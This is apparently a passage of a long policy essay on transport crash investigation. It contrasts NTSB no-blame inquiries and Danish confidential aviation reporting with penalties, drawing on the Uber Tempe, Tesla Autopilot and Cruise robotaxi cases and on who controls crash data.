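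The bar can make it harder for accident victims to prove their case, though. After six fishermen died when their boat sank off New Jersey, their families' expert based some of his opinions on a 14-page NTSB document that combined the facts with the probable cause, and the court excluded all of those opinions. Rosa warned in 2018 that the NTSB had begun to combine factual and probable cause reports in aviation cases too, which could keep more factual material out of court. The NTSB's long reports on road crashes also combine them, so a lawyer in a case like Williston or Tempe would do better to use the factual reports in the public docket.

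The NTSB's backlog can also delay families' lawsuits for long periods, Rosa reports, while the parties wait for data or wreckage. She recommends giving litigants earlier access to factual material, which would help them without letting the board's opinion on the cause into court.

Companies can use the protections too. In *Caves v. Beechcraft Corp.*, an aircraft manufacturer was both a party to the NTSB's investigation and a defendant in a lawsuit over the same crash. It refused to hand over its communications with the NTSB, including drafts and comments, and cited an NTSB regulation as one of its reasons. A company in that position can help investigators shape the factual record while keeping its side of the discussion from the people suing it. But section 1154(b) covers only the board's reports, and does not stop plaintiffs from demanding the test results, emails and design records that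 the company had before the crash.

The bar can also help victims. In the Tempe case, the NTSB found that the pedestrian had crossed unsafely, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. If the case had gone to a civil trial, Uber could not have put that finding to the jury.

### Whether protection brings in more reports

The best evidence on disclosure comes from schemes for reporting incidents in which nobody was hurt. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, a US aviation safety official, complained that nobody investigated near-accidents, even though they left "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story". Christensen, an official at Denmark's aviation regulator, quotes him in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* (2007) and says that the first American reporting system followed a 1974 crash near Washington that killed 92 people.

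The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA has run it since 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots and removes the names from their reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot who has committed another violation in the previous five years cannot use it.

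The effect of immunity is easier to judge by comparing reporting before and after a change in protection than by counting reports to NASA, because some pilots would report anyway. Denmark's protection changed in 1997, when the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of the reports it had long received from pilots. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen.

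In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to make reporting in civil aviation compulsory. The authorities could no longer disclose the reports, and prosecutors could not use a report against the person who filed it, as Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002. Air traffic controllers, who work for a company called Naviair, had been reluctant to report cases in which aircraft came too close together. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the aviation industry and government group GAIN, gives figures for their reports based on an account by Naviair's head of incident investigation.

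| Danish reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the regulator, 1996 and 1998, around the forced disclosure | Baseline | Down by half |
| Flight reports, around the 2001 law | Baseline | Up by more than 75% |
| All controllers' reports, around the 2001 law | 15 in a year | 980 in a year |
| Controllers' reports of aircraft too close together | 15 in a year | 40 to 50 in a year |

The rise from 15 to 980 reports overstates the change because the two figures cover different kinds of events. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have been about aircraft that came too close together, while the new system also covered many lesser events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. The only like-for-like comparison is between reports of aircraft too close together. These roughly tripled, which is still a large increase in reports of events that matter a great deal for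 safety.

Immunity may not be the only reason reporting rose. The same law made it an offence not to report, and Naviair ran a big campaign to explain the system to its controllers. Part of the increase in flight reports may also have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If those reports had fallen by half after 1997 and stayed there until 2001, a 75 percent rise would have brought them back to about 88 percent of the 1996 level. The regulator said the rise was more than 75 percent, so flight reports may have recovered completely.

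The fall in reporting after 1997 is better evidence that confidentiality matters, because Denmark did not change the duty to report then. But it is a single before-and-after comparison, and it shows what happened when reports became public, not when they led to punishment. Together, the figures make it likely that protection increases reporting, but they do not show how much of the increase would have happened without the duty to report.

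More reports also do not prove that flying became safer. Denmark's best example concerns planes that entered a runway without permission. The reports showed that the problem mainly affected leisure flying and was confined to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a safety campaign, and reported cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Pilots might have reported fewer of them, but the regulator might never have located the problem without the reports.

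### Why "no blame" has exceptions

James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, thought "no blame" was an improvement on punishing everyone. But he thought it failed to deal with people who deliberately and repeatedly took dangerous risks, and gave no way to distinguish blameworthy acts from honest mistakes. In his foreword to the *Roadmap*, he preferred a "just culture", in which an organisation agrees in advance where to draw the line between the two. He wrote that organisations which had tried this judged only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events to be blameworthy.

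A just culture is a policy on when to punish people, whereas a no-blame investigation leaves that decision to somebody else. An airline can discipline a reckless pilot while the safety investigator works out why the airline's checks did not stop that pilot.

GAIN describes two of Reason's tests for judging an unsafe act. The foresight test is whether the person knowingly did something an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely, such as working under the influence of a drug. Under the substitution test, the individual is probably not to blame if another well-motivated and equally qualified person might have made the same mistake in the same situation.

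Denmark's rules set similar limits. A person must report within 72 hours to be immune, and immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage or substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). It does not cover gross negligence either, and in such cases Naviair's investigators can give the person's name to management. They can also do this if they doubt a controller's competence, and the company may then retrain the controller or remove them from duty. SKYbrary stresses that this is not a punishment, though a controller who loses a job this way might feel punished.

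Because the immunity excludes accidents, it does not prevent people hurt in an accident from seeking justice. The harder problem is that a person deciding whether to report a mistake cannot be sure how someone else will classify it. New Zealand's aviation regulator adopted recklessness as its threshold for passing information from a safety investigation to law enforcement. But the country's aviation law also punished carelessness, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report. An exception for gross negligence may therefore discourage some of the reports the immunity was meant to encourage, especially if the law defines the exception loosely.

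### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo belonging to Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The unit was using the car to test an automated driving system still in development. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

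The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was then about 370 feet away, traveling at 45 mph. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she would go next.

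By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's design allowed. Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable impact, and relied on the operator to do so. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. It disabled the automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to Fortune (2019).

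Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards her phone for a long time. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It added three contributing factors within Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way to deal with operators who came to trust the automation too much. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe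 of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that members also criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving.

The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe is a good example of investigators tracing causes into an organisation. Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*. But inquiries that can lead to blame can also reach such causes. NHTSA, an enforcement regulator, examined Tesla's design choices closely in its second Autopilot inquiry. In Tempe, much of the evidence about the crash came from a camera and driving data, which did not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Uber's staff may have been more open about how the company managed risk because they were talking to the NTSB rather than an enforcement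 regulator, but the outcome does not prove it.

The NTSB also named one person in the probable cause, which is hard to reconcile with an inquiry that assigns no blame. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and error, called this "highly surprising". The NTSB had accepted research showing that people become less vigilant after even short periods of monitoring automation, and in its findings it called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It could have named Uber's reliance on a single person to watch the road as the probable cause, and her distraction as a contributing factor. As in the Williston report, the probable cause alone gives a misleading idea of what the board found.

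The criminal inquiry was much narrower. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote on 4 March 2019 that her office would review only whether to bring charges. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons, according to Jones Day (2019), a law firm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether she thought the evidence was too weak or whether the criminal law did not cover Uber's conduct. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, as reported in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019).

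In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Reason's tests show why Vasquez's case was difficult. A trained operator would know that looking at a phone makes a crash more likely, so she seems to fail the foresight test. For the substitution test, the research on vigilance suggests that many other operators would also have stopped watching the road, though not that they would all have picked up a phone. A court could reasonably hold her responsible for her choice even though Uber had put her in a job that people do badly.

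Each process left out something important. The NTSB did not decide whether anyone deserved punishment or owed compensation. Vasquez's prosecution produced a conviction but no official account of Uber's safety management or Arizona's oversight. Herzberg's family settled with Uber soon after the crash, so their claim never reached a trial, which might have tested whether the company was legally at fault.

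After the crash, Uber made changes, including allowing Volvo's emergency braking to work while Uber's own system was driving. The NTSB said this reduced the risk. But Uber also faced possible prosecution and intense public criticism at the time, so the changes cannot be attributed to the no-blame investigation alone.

Timing also limited what the investigation could contribute to the decision on Uber, because Polk cleared the company more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Federal investigators had announced soon after the crash that the automatic braking was off, so she could have known that, but she did not have the board's completed findings on how Uber managed risk. Section 1154(b) would not have prevented her from reading those findings if they had been ready.

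## The case that findings need penalties behind them

A no-blame investigation may find out why a crash happened, but nobody has to act on its findings. In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla to find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention. Six months later, Walter Huang died in Mountain View in a Tesla that still monitored attention by measuring torque on the steering wheel. Tesla had not replied to the NTSB, and the law did not require it to.

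The first argument for penalties is that an accurate report changes nothing if its recipient can ignore it, and Tesla's long silence supports this. The second is that some companies will admit what happened only if they would be worse off hiding it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for example, gave regulators an incomplete account of a 2023 crash in San Francisco.

### What happens to a recommendation

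The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires only the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, to answer the NTSB's recommendations. The Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and may adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and reasons for whatever it refuses, and the board must publish it. This part of the law does not mention manufacturers.

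The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks all other recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and to send updates at least once a year.

A binding recommendation would be an order, and a company would want to contest it in court, which it cannot do now because the board's findings have no legal consequences. That is a good reason not to make recommendations binding, but a weaker reason to let companies leave them unanswered, because a duty to reply would not force anyone to change a product.

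The NTSB grades each reply to its recommendations, but none of the grades carries a penalty. Its *Status Explanation* defines them. A recommendation stays open, with the response marked acceptable or unacceptable, until the recipient finishes the work or the board stops pursuing it. "Closed—Acceptable Action" means the recipient complied, and a similar grade covers an alternative that achieves the same aim. "Closed—Reconsidered" means the recipient persuaded the board to drop the recommendation. "Closed—Unacceptable Action" usually means the board sees no point in arguing further, and a separate version covers recipients that never replied.

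Even so, the NTSB has a strong record for a body that cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed. The aviation news outlet AIN gave the same percentage in 2007.

However, the figure leaves out open recommendations, which include many of the disputes. At the end of 2025, the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations with responses the board considered unacceptable. NHTSA had 62 of them, more than any other agency. During the year the board closed five NHTSA recommendations as acceptable and none as unacceptable, so counting only closed recommendations would give NHTSA a perfect score.

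Some recipients of safety recommendations act quickly. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately, according to the board's annual report. The board also counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, which are improvements that resulted from an investigation without a formal recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle in Pennsylvania overran its stopping point, the operator cut the approach speed at end-of-line stations from 15 mph to 5 mph.

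These examples weaken the claim that findings need penalties, but they do not show that persuasion works on its own. Most transport operators also answer to a regulator, and they can expect lawsuits if they ignore a known danger. In April 2026 the board closed three recommendations prompted by a crash that killed ten people. It had decided that De Havilland Canada, an aircraft manufacturer, had done enough, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. But the board had also written to the American and Canadian aviation regulators about the crash, so the company had reason to expect an order if it did nothing.

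The duty to reply at least puts a refusal on the record. When NHTSA (2020) answered the board's recommendation that it evaluate Autopilot for defects, on 22 June 2020, it wrote that it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted" and asked the board to close the matter as reconsidered. It also rejected the 2017 recommendation to verify that Level 2 systems work only in the conditions they were designed for. Those conditions include speed, weather, lighting and traffic as well as road type. The systems also differ widely, and remote updates keep changing them. Federal standards must be objective and practicable, and NHTSA thought one covering all of this would be extraordinarily challenging, "if not impossible".

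The second refusal raises a real difficulty, although NHTSA could have started with road type alone, which was the board's main concern at Williston. The first refusal became harder to defend when NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Autopilot 14 months later.

In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedures for handling recommendations. Its agencies must now meet the NTSB at least quarterly and tell the department's leadership about serious disagreements, including those over the cost of regulation. This makes it harder for an agency to leave a dispute unresolved, but the agency may still refuse a recommendation.

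### Tesla's 882 days

At the February 2020 meeting on Huang's death, NTSB chair Robert Sumwalt said the board had waited 881 days for Tesla to answer its 2017 recommendations. Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had answered promptly, according to Engadget's *NTSB chair eviscerates Tesla for inaction over Autopilot concerns* (2020). An NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that silence like Tesla's was "not the norm".

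Tesla said it had updated Autopilot, partly to warn inattentive drivers more often, but it did not write to the board to explain how this met the recommendation. Even a prompt reply might not have saved Huang, because six months is a short time to design a new monitoring system and fit it to cars already on the road.

Tesla had still not replied when Jennifer Homendy, who had succeeded Sumwalt, wrote to its chief executive, Elon Musk, in October 2021. The board had been waiting for nearly 1,500 days. The other five manufacturers had all replied, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Homendy objected that Tesla was offering its Full Self-Driving test software to more owners without first fixing "the very design shortcomings" implicated in earlier fatal crashes, Insurance Journal (2021) reported.

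Tesla ignored the NTSB, which could not penalise it, but in the same month it met a deadline set by NHTSA, which could. NHTSA had sent the company an 11-page request for information about Autopilot, the same product, in August 2021. Tesla delivered a partial response by the deadline, three days before Homendy's letter, according to Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*.

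The comparison is imperfect because NHTSA wanted information that Tesla already had, while the NTSB wanted a new design. Tesla's answer to NHTSA was also less useful to the public, because Tesla asked the agency to keep the entire submission confidential. A reply to the NTSB's recommendations would have publicly explained Tesla's reasoning.

Autopilot changed because of the December 2023 recall, which added warnings but still let owners use Autosteer on roads with cross traffic. It is unclear whether Tesla ever formally answered the NTSB. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives no closing date for the recommendation on driver monitoring. In September 2026 a member of Congress was still asking for federal action on the misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

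The other five manufacturers replied without any threat of a penalty, so most companies do not need one to reply. But a reply may not lead to a safer car. Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW told the board how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the board accepted their replies. Shepardson reported that Ford promised in March 2026 to give the BlueCruise recommendations "serious consideration", which does not commit it to adopting them.

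The Tesla case therefore supports a narrower claim than critics who think the NTSB is too weak might make. An agency with legal powers had to take up the board's findings, but it did not have to be the board itself. NHTSA had those powers, and the obstacle in 2020 was that it declined to use them.

### The Cruise crash and what officials learned

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Cruise says the collision was unavoidable and that the car then mistook it for a side impact. The car did not detect that the woman was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was critically injured.

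The car's second movement was the technical failure. A separate failure began the next morning, when Cruise started briefing officials.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what NHTSA learned and when:

- **Morning of 3 October.** Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA by video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part did not play.
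- **That afternoon.** Cruise filed the report that federal rules require within a day of such a crash. The form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left out the dragging.
- **The same day.** Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video.
- **Ten days after the crash.** Cruise filed another report and did not correct the omission.

Cruise's 30-day report did mention the dragging, according to the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024). The report was due about a week after California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

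State officials had a similar experience. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had played it a video that ended before the dragging. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise initially thought the DMV had seen the whole video, and later discovered that streaming problems had interfered. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying both that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped operating elsewhere too.

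Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong with the briefings, and Cruise released the firm's 195-page report in January 2024. Some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were to brief officials. Those colleagues learned of it "on the fly" as they watched the video, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Even then, nobody at Cruise mentioned it. Staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself" (report quoted in Fortune, 2024), even when the video would not play.

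The law firm attributed much of this to Cruise's preoccupation with the press. Early coverage had suggested that the robotaxi caused the crash, and Cruise was intent on showing that a human driver had hit the woman first. Cruise never corrected its press statement after learning the full facts, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The law firm also criticised Cruise's "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

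The firm's report concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. That conclusion warrants some caution. Smith pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about General Motors' own.

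### What each body punished

By then, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, had joined NHTSA and the California Public Utilities Commission in looking into the crash, according to Smart Cities Dive. The utilities commission regulates paid rides in driverless cars. The table shows which failure each action addressed.

| Body | Action | Failure addressed |
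|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspended driverless permits | Both |
| Cruise, under NHTSA's recall rules, November 2023 | Recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash | Technical |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | Settlement of $112,500 | Disclosure |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty | Disclosure |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | Criminal charge, deferred for three years, and a $500,000 fine | Disclosure |

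Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the figure for the state settlement, and *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash* gives the figure for NHTSA's penalty.

All three financial penalties, totalling about $2.1 million, were for what Cruise told officials, not for dragging the woman. The recall required a software repair, and only the DMV's suspension penalised the company for how its cars drove. The law firm nevertheless blamed the suspension on the disclosure failure, which it called a self-inflicted wound by senior staff. The firm may be right about what angered officials, but the DMV's stated reasons included the danger of the cars themselves.

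Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under the agreement, Cruise admitted the offence, and prosecutors would not pursue the case if the company cooperated, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it every year for three years. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion about intent. No court tested either account, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

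In December 2024, a month after the agreement, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had lost its permits, its leaders and a year of progress because of the crash, so the crash probably contributed to that decision, but the fines were far too small to have caused it.

### Whether penalties made Cruise more candid

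The threat of a penalty did not produce an honest report from Cruise. On 3 October, the company was already legally required to describe the whole crash, but its report left out the dragging. Yet it handed over the full video the same day, which would be odd if it were determined to hide what the video showed. If the law firm is right, the people involved were disorganised and fixated on the press, and were not weighing the risk of a fine.

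Cruise was much more open once it was in trouble. It published the law firm's findings, gave prosecutors some documents it could have withheld as privileged, and made witnesses available. The Justice Department cited this cooperation as one reason for deferring prosecution. When Cruise offered to settle the state commission's case, a judge ordered it to attach the law firm's report, according to a filing by Cruise. Sanctions, or the fear of worse ones, probably did bring out a lot of information, but it concerned a failure that officials had already discovered.

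Cruise's robotaxi business closed, so nobody will find out whether the compliance programme would have made its next crash report more honest. Other companies may have learned from Cruise's example, but a single case is not enough to show that.

A simple calculation helps to explain when a penalty should encourage honesty. Suppose admitting a failure costs a company *D*, in repairs, lost business and any punishment for the failure itself. If the company hides the failure and officials find out, it pays *D* plus an extra penalty *S* for hiding it. If the chance of discovery is *q*, hiding the failure has an expected cost of *q* × (*D* + *S*). Honesty is cheaper when that is more than *D*, which gives:

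*q* > *D* / (*D* + *S*)

The table applies this to invented figures, except that the $2 million penalty is close to what Cruise paid.

| Cost of admitting the failure | Extra penalty for hiding it | Honesty is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | 83% |
| $10 million | $200 million | 5% |
| $1 million | $2 million | 33% |

In the first row, a company that cared only about money would stay quiet unless it was almost certain to be caught. Losing a permit is more like the second row, which suggests that the DMV's suspension was a far stronger warning to other robotaxi companies than all the fines combined. The third row shows that protecting honest reports, which reduces the consequences of an admission, also encourages honesty, even if the penalty for concealment stays the same.

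Heavier punishment for the original failure, by contrast, raises *D* and so gives a company more reason to hide what happened. Someone who wants candour should therefore be wary of penalties in general but can still support penalties for concealment.

Denmark's 2001 aviation law protected people who reported incidents and penalized those who did not. This approach is the best reply to the second claim for penalties, and it does not require giving up no-blame investigation.

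Combining the two is harder when it's unclear whether a bad report is dishonest or just hurried. A company that has one day to describe a crash will sometimes get it wrong. If it fears that prosecutors will treat every omission as a lie, its lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible. Cruise's first report might have been incomplete because it was rushed. Its second is much harder to excuse, because by then the company had known about the dragging for more than a week and only had to add it.

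## Who controls the evidence

NHTSA learned what Cruise's car had done in San Francisco mainly from Cruise. Regulators and safety investigators often depend on the manufacturer in this way, because a modern car records data about its own crash and the manufacturer may be the only one able to read it. If a regulator and an investigator obtain different evidence, they could reach different conclusions even when answering the same question.

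### What each agency can demand

NHTSA usually begins with an information request, a letter of detailed questions with a deadline. It can also subpoena records, or issue an order requiring "any person" to file reports or answer specific questions. A special order goes to one company and a general order to many. A company that answers a general order late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

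These powers let NHTSA study a whole fleet or industry. In its second Autopilot inquiry, it sent several information requests to Tesla and rival manufacturers. The requests covered engineering details, what the companies had told customers, and how each decided whether its system had played a part in a crash.

The NTSB can issue subpoenas too, but much of its technical evidence comes through the party system. To become a party, a company signs an agreement that forbids it to withhold anything it learns during the investigation. Featherston and Sterman explain in *Fly By* that in aviation the NTSB keeps control of the evidence, though other agencies may get access to it.

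Police usually arrive first at a road crash. After the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, state police interviewed the driver, obtained a blood sample under a warrant and downloaded the crash data from one of the cars she hit. The NTSB obtained her phone records but not the phone. In the Williston case, the truck driver refused the NTSB's requests for an interview. A no-blame investigation may therefore rely partly on evidence that police collected to establish blame.

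### The crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Under the current version, in effect since 16 June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and companies report less serious crashes monthly.

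Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal the order, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. NHTSA kept the order but eased the reporting duties. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, which had been one day. The extra time may make first reports more accurate, since Cruise had only a day to write the one that left out the dragging. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. That change loses information, because most crashes that police record do not set off an airbag.

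NHTSA left the order unchanged in 2026. In a notice published that May, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency answered fourteen public comments and said it planned to write the order into its regulations. The current version, issued in April 2025, expires after three years.

Some commenters wanted independent checks on what companies report. NHTSA declined, saying that checks would delay the reports and that it also reads police reports, press coverage and owners' complaints. Avoiding delay is a good reason to accept reports before verifying them, but NHTSA could still check a sample afterwards. Companies have made mistakes in even basic entries. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash-data page that companies had labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

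The agency also refused to require mileage reports, saying the order is an early warning and not a way to compare technologies. It can still request mileage during an investigation, but outsiders have a count of crashes without the mileage they need to calculate a crash rate.

### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, which can come from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story. Ford learned of the San Antonio BlueCruise crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford's cars were sending it data, but the data did not include whether an airbag had gone off.

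The NTSB found that Tesla filed 2,439 of the Level 2 reports submitted from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Nine other manufacturers each filed fewer than ten. Most of Tesla's reports originated from telemetry, the data a car sends to its maker. The table gives approximate numbers calculated from the board's percentages.

| | Reports that began with telemetry | Reports from other sources | Total |
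|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,020 | 420 | 2,439 |
| All other manufacturers | 100 | 330 | 430 |

Telemetry explains much but not all of the gap. Tesla still accounts for more than half of the reports that did not begin with telemetry, even though more than half of 2023 models from nine large competitors could combine steering and speed control. Tesla's customers may use driver assistance more, use it on harder roads, or crash more often while using it. Researchers cannot tell which from the database because it contains no mileage.

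The order therefore makes a careful manufacturer look worse than one that waits for customers to complain, because a manufacturer with good telemetry discovers more crashes and has to report them. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to have telemetry that alerts the manufacturer to any reportable crash.

### Data that only the manufacturer can read

Tesla gave the NTSB 53 kinds of measurement from Joshua Brown's car, covering the 42 hours before the Williston crash. No commercial tool could read the car's memory, so investigators relied on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the data. Tesla could not supply the car's route, so investigators worked it out from the car's starting point, speed and turns. The NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer.

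In 2024 the NTSB still depended on the manufacturer for evidence. It needed Ford's help to read the BlueCruise data, and Ford needed a special tool from the company that supplied the driver-monitoring system. Without that help, neither the board nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio the BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and in Philadelphia it saved only the last two seconds before impact.

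Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements around a crash. Federal rules specify what the recorder must store and require manufacturers to make a tool for reading it available. But the rules do not require the recorder to store whether automation was steering. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended standardized data on automation and regular reports of crashes and mileage.

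NHTSA (2018) replied that it would work with SAE International on an industry standard and rely on voluntary guidance until companies agreed on one. In 2022 it proposed that recorders keep data from the 20 seconds before a crash instead of five, and take ten readings a second instead of two. The NTSB (2022) welcomed the longer recording but was "disappointed" that the proposal barely addressed automation. It pointed out that the European Union had just begun requiring recorders in new models to store data on driver-assistance systems.

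In 2026 the NTSB closed its three 2017 recommendations on data as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded", according to its letters of 14 April, and replaced them with new ones. Besides the telemetry recommendation, it asked NHTSA to require recorders in new Level 2 cars to store whether the system was available and on, what alerts it gave and whether it had faults. The new recommendations do not repeat the request for mileage.

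When recordings are missing, NHTSA sometimes has to use the company's own description of a crash. In the second Autopilot inquiry, when NHTSA had no video or logs for one of the 510 later crashes, it used Tesla's list of the material the company held to decide how confident to be in its own assessment. NHTSA reported that the 510 crashes supported conclusions similar to those from the 446 crashes it had studied in detail.

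The mix of crashes was quite different, though. Frontal collisions made up 32 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second. The fall does not show that Tesla's accounts were misleading, because the first group included the collisions with emergency vehicles that had prompted the inquiry, and Tesla's software had changed in the meantime. But the difference is a reason to be cautious about treating the second group as confirmation of the first.

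### Whether access explains the disagreement

Unequal access to evidence explains little of the disagreement in the Williston case, since NHTSA's crash investigators had the same record of warnings as the NTSB. NHTSA compared Brown's distraction with other Autopilot crashes, while the NTSB compared it with the rest of his trip. Each agency mostly had the evidence it had chosen to seek, so their evidence differed largely because they asked different questions.

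Access to evidence mattered more in the second Autopilot inquiry because NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems, and an investigation of one crash would not normally produce that comparison. Video and logs from hundreds of crashes also brought NHTSA closer to the NTSB's conclusion from a single trip, which suggests that better evidence can narrow a disagreement between the agencies.

Relying on the manufacturer can also lead both agencies to make the same mistake. If both use the company's reading of the same log, their agreement does not independently confirm that reading. There is no sign that this happened at Williston, where investigators also used physical evidence and a witness's account to reconstruct the crash. Such a mistake would be harder to detect in a case where the main question is what the software was doing.

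### Tesla's removal from the Mountain View investigation

Tesla's dispute with the NTSB in April 2018 was about who could publish crash data, and when. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) reports that on 27 March, four days after Walter Huang's death, Tesla said it did not know the cause and would share no more details until the investigation ended. But on 30 March, Tesla said that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before impact.

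Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, phoned Elon Musk on 6 April and reminded him that Tesla had signed the party agreement, that it had already broken the rules once by releasing crash data, and that the board usually removes parties that do so. Musk said Tesla wanted to stay. On about 10 April, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla said in another statement that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

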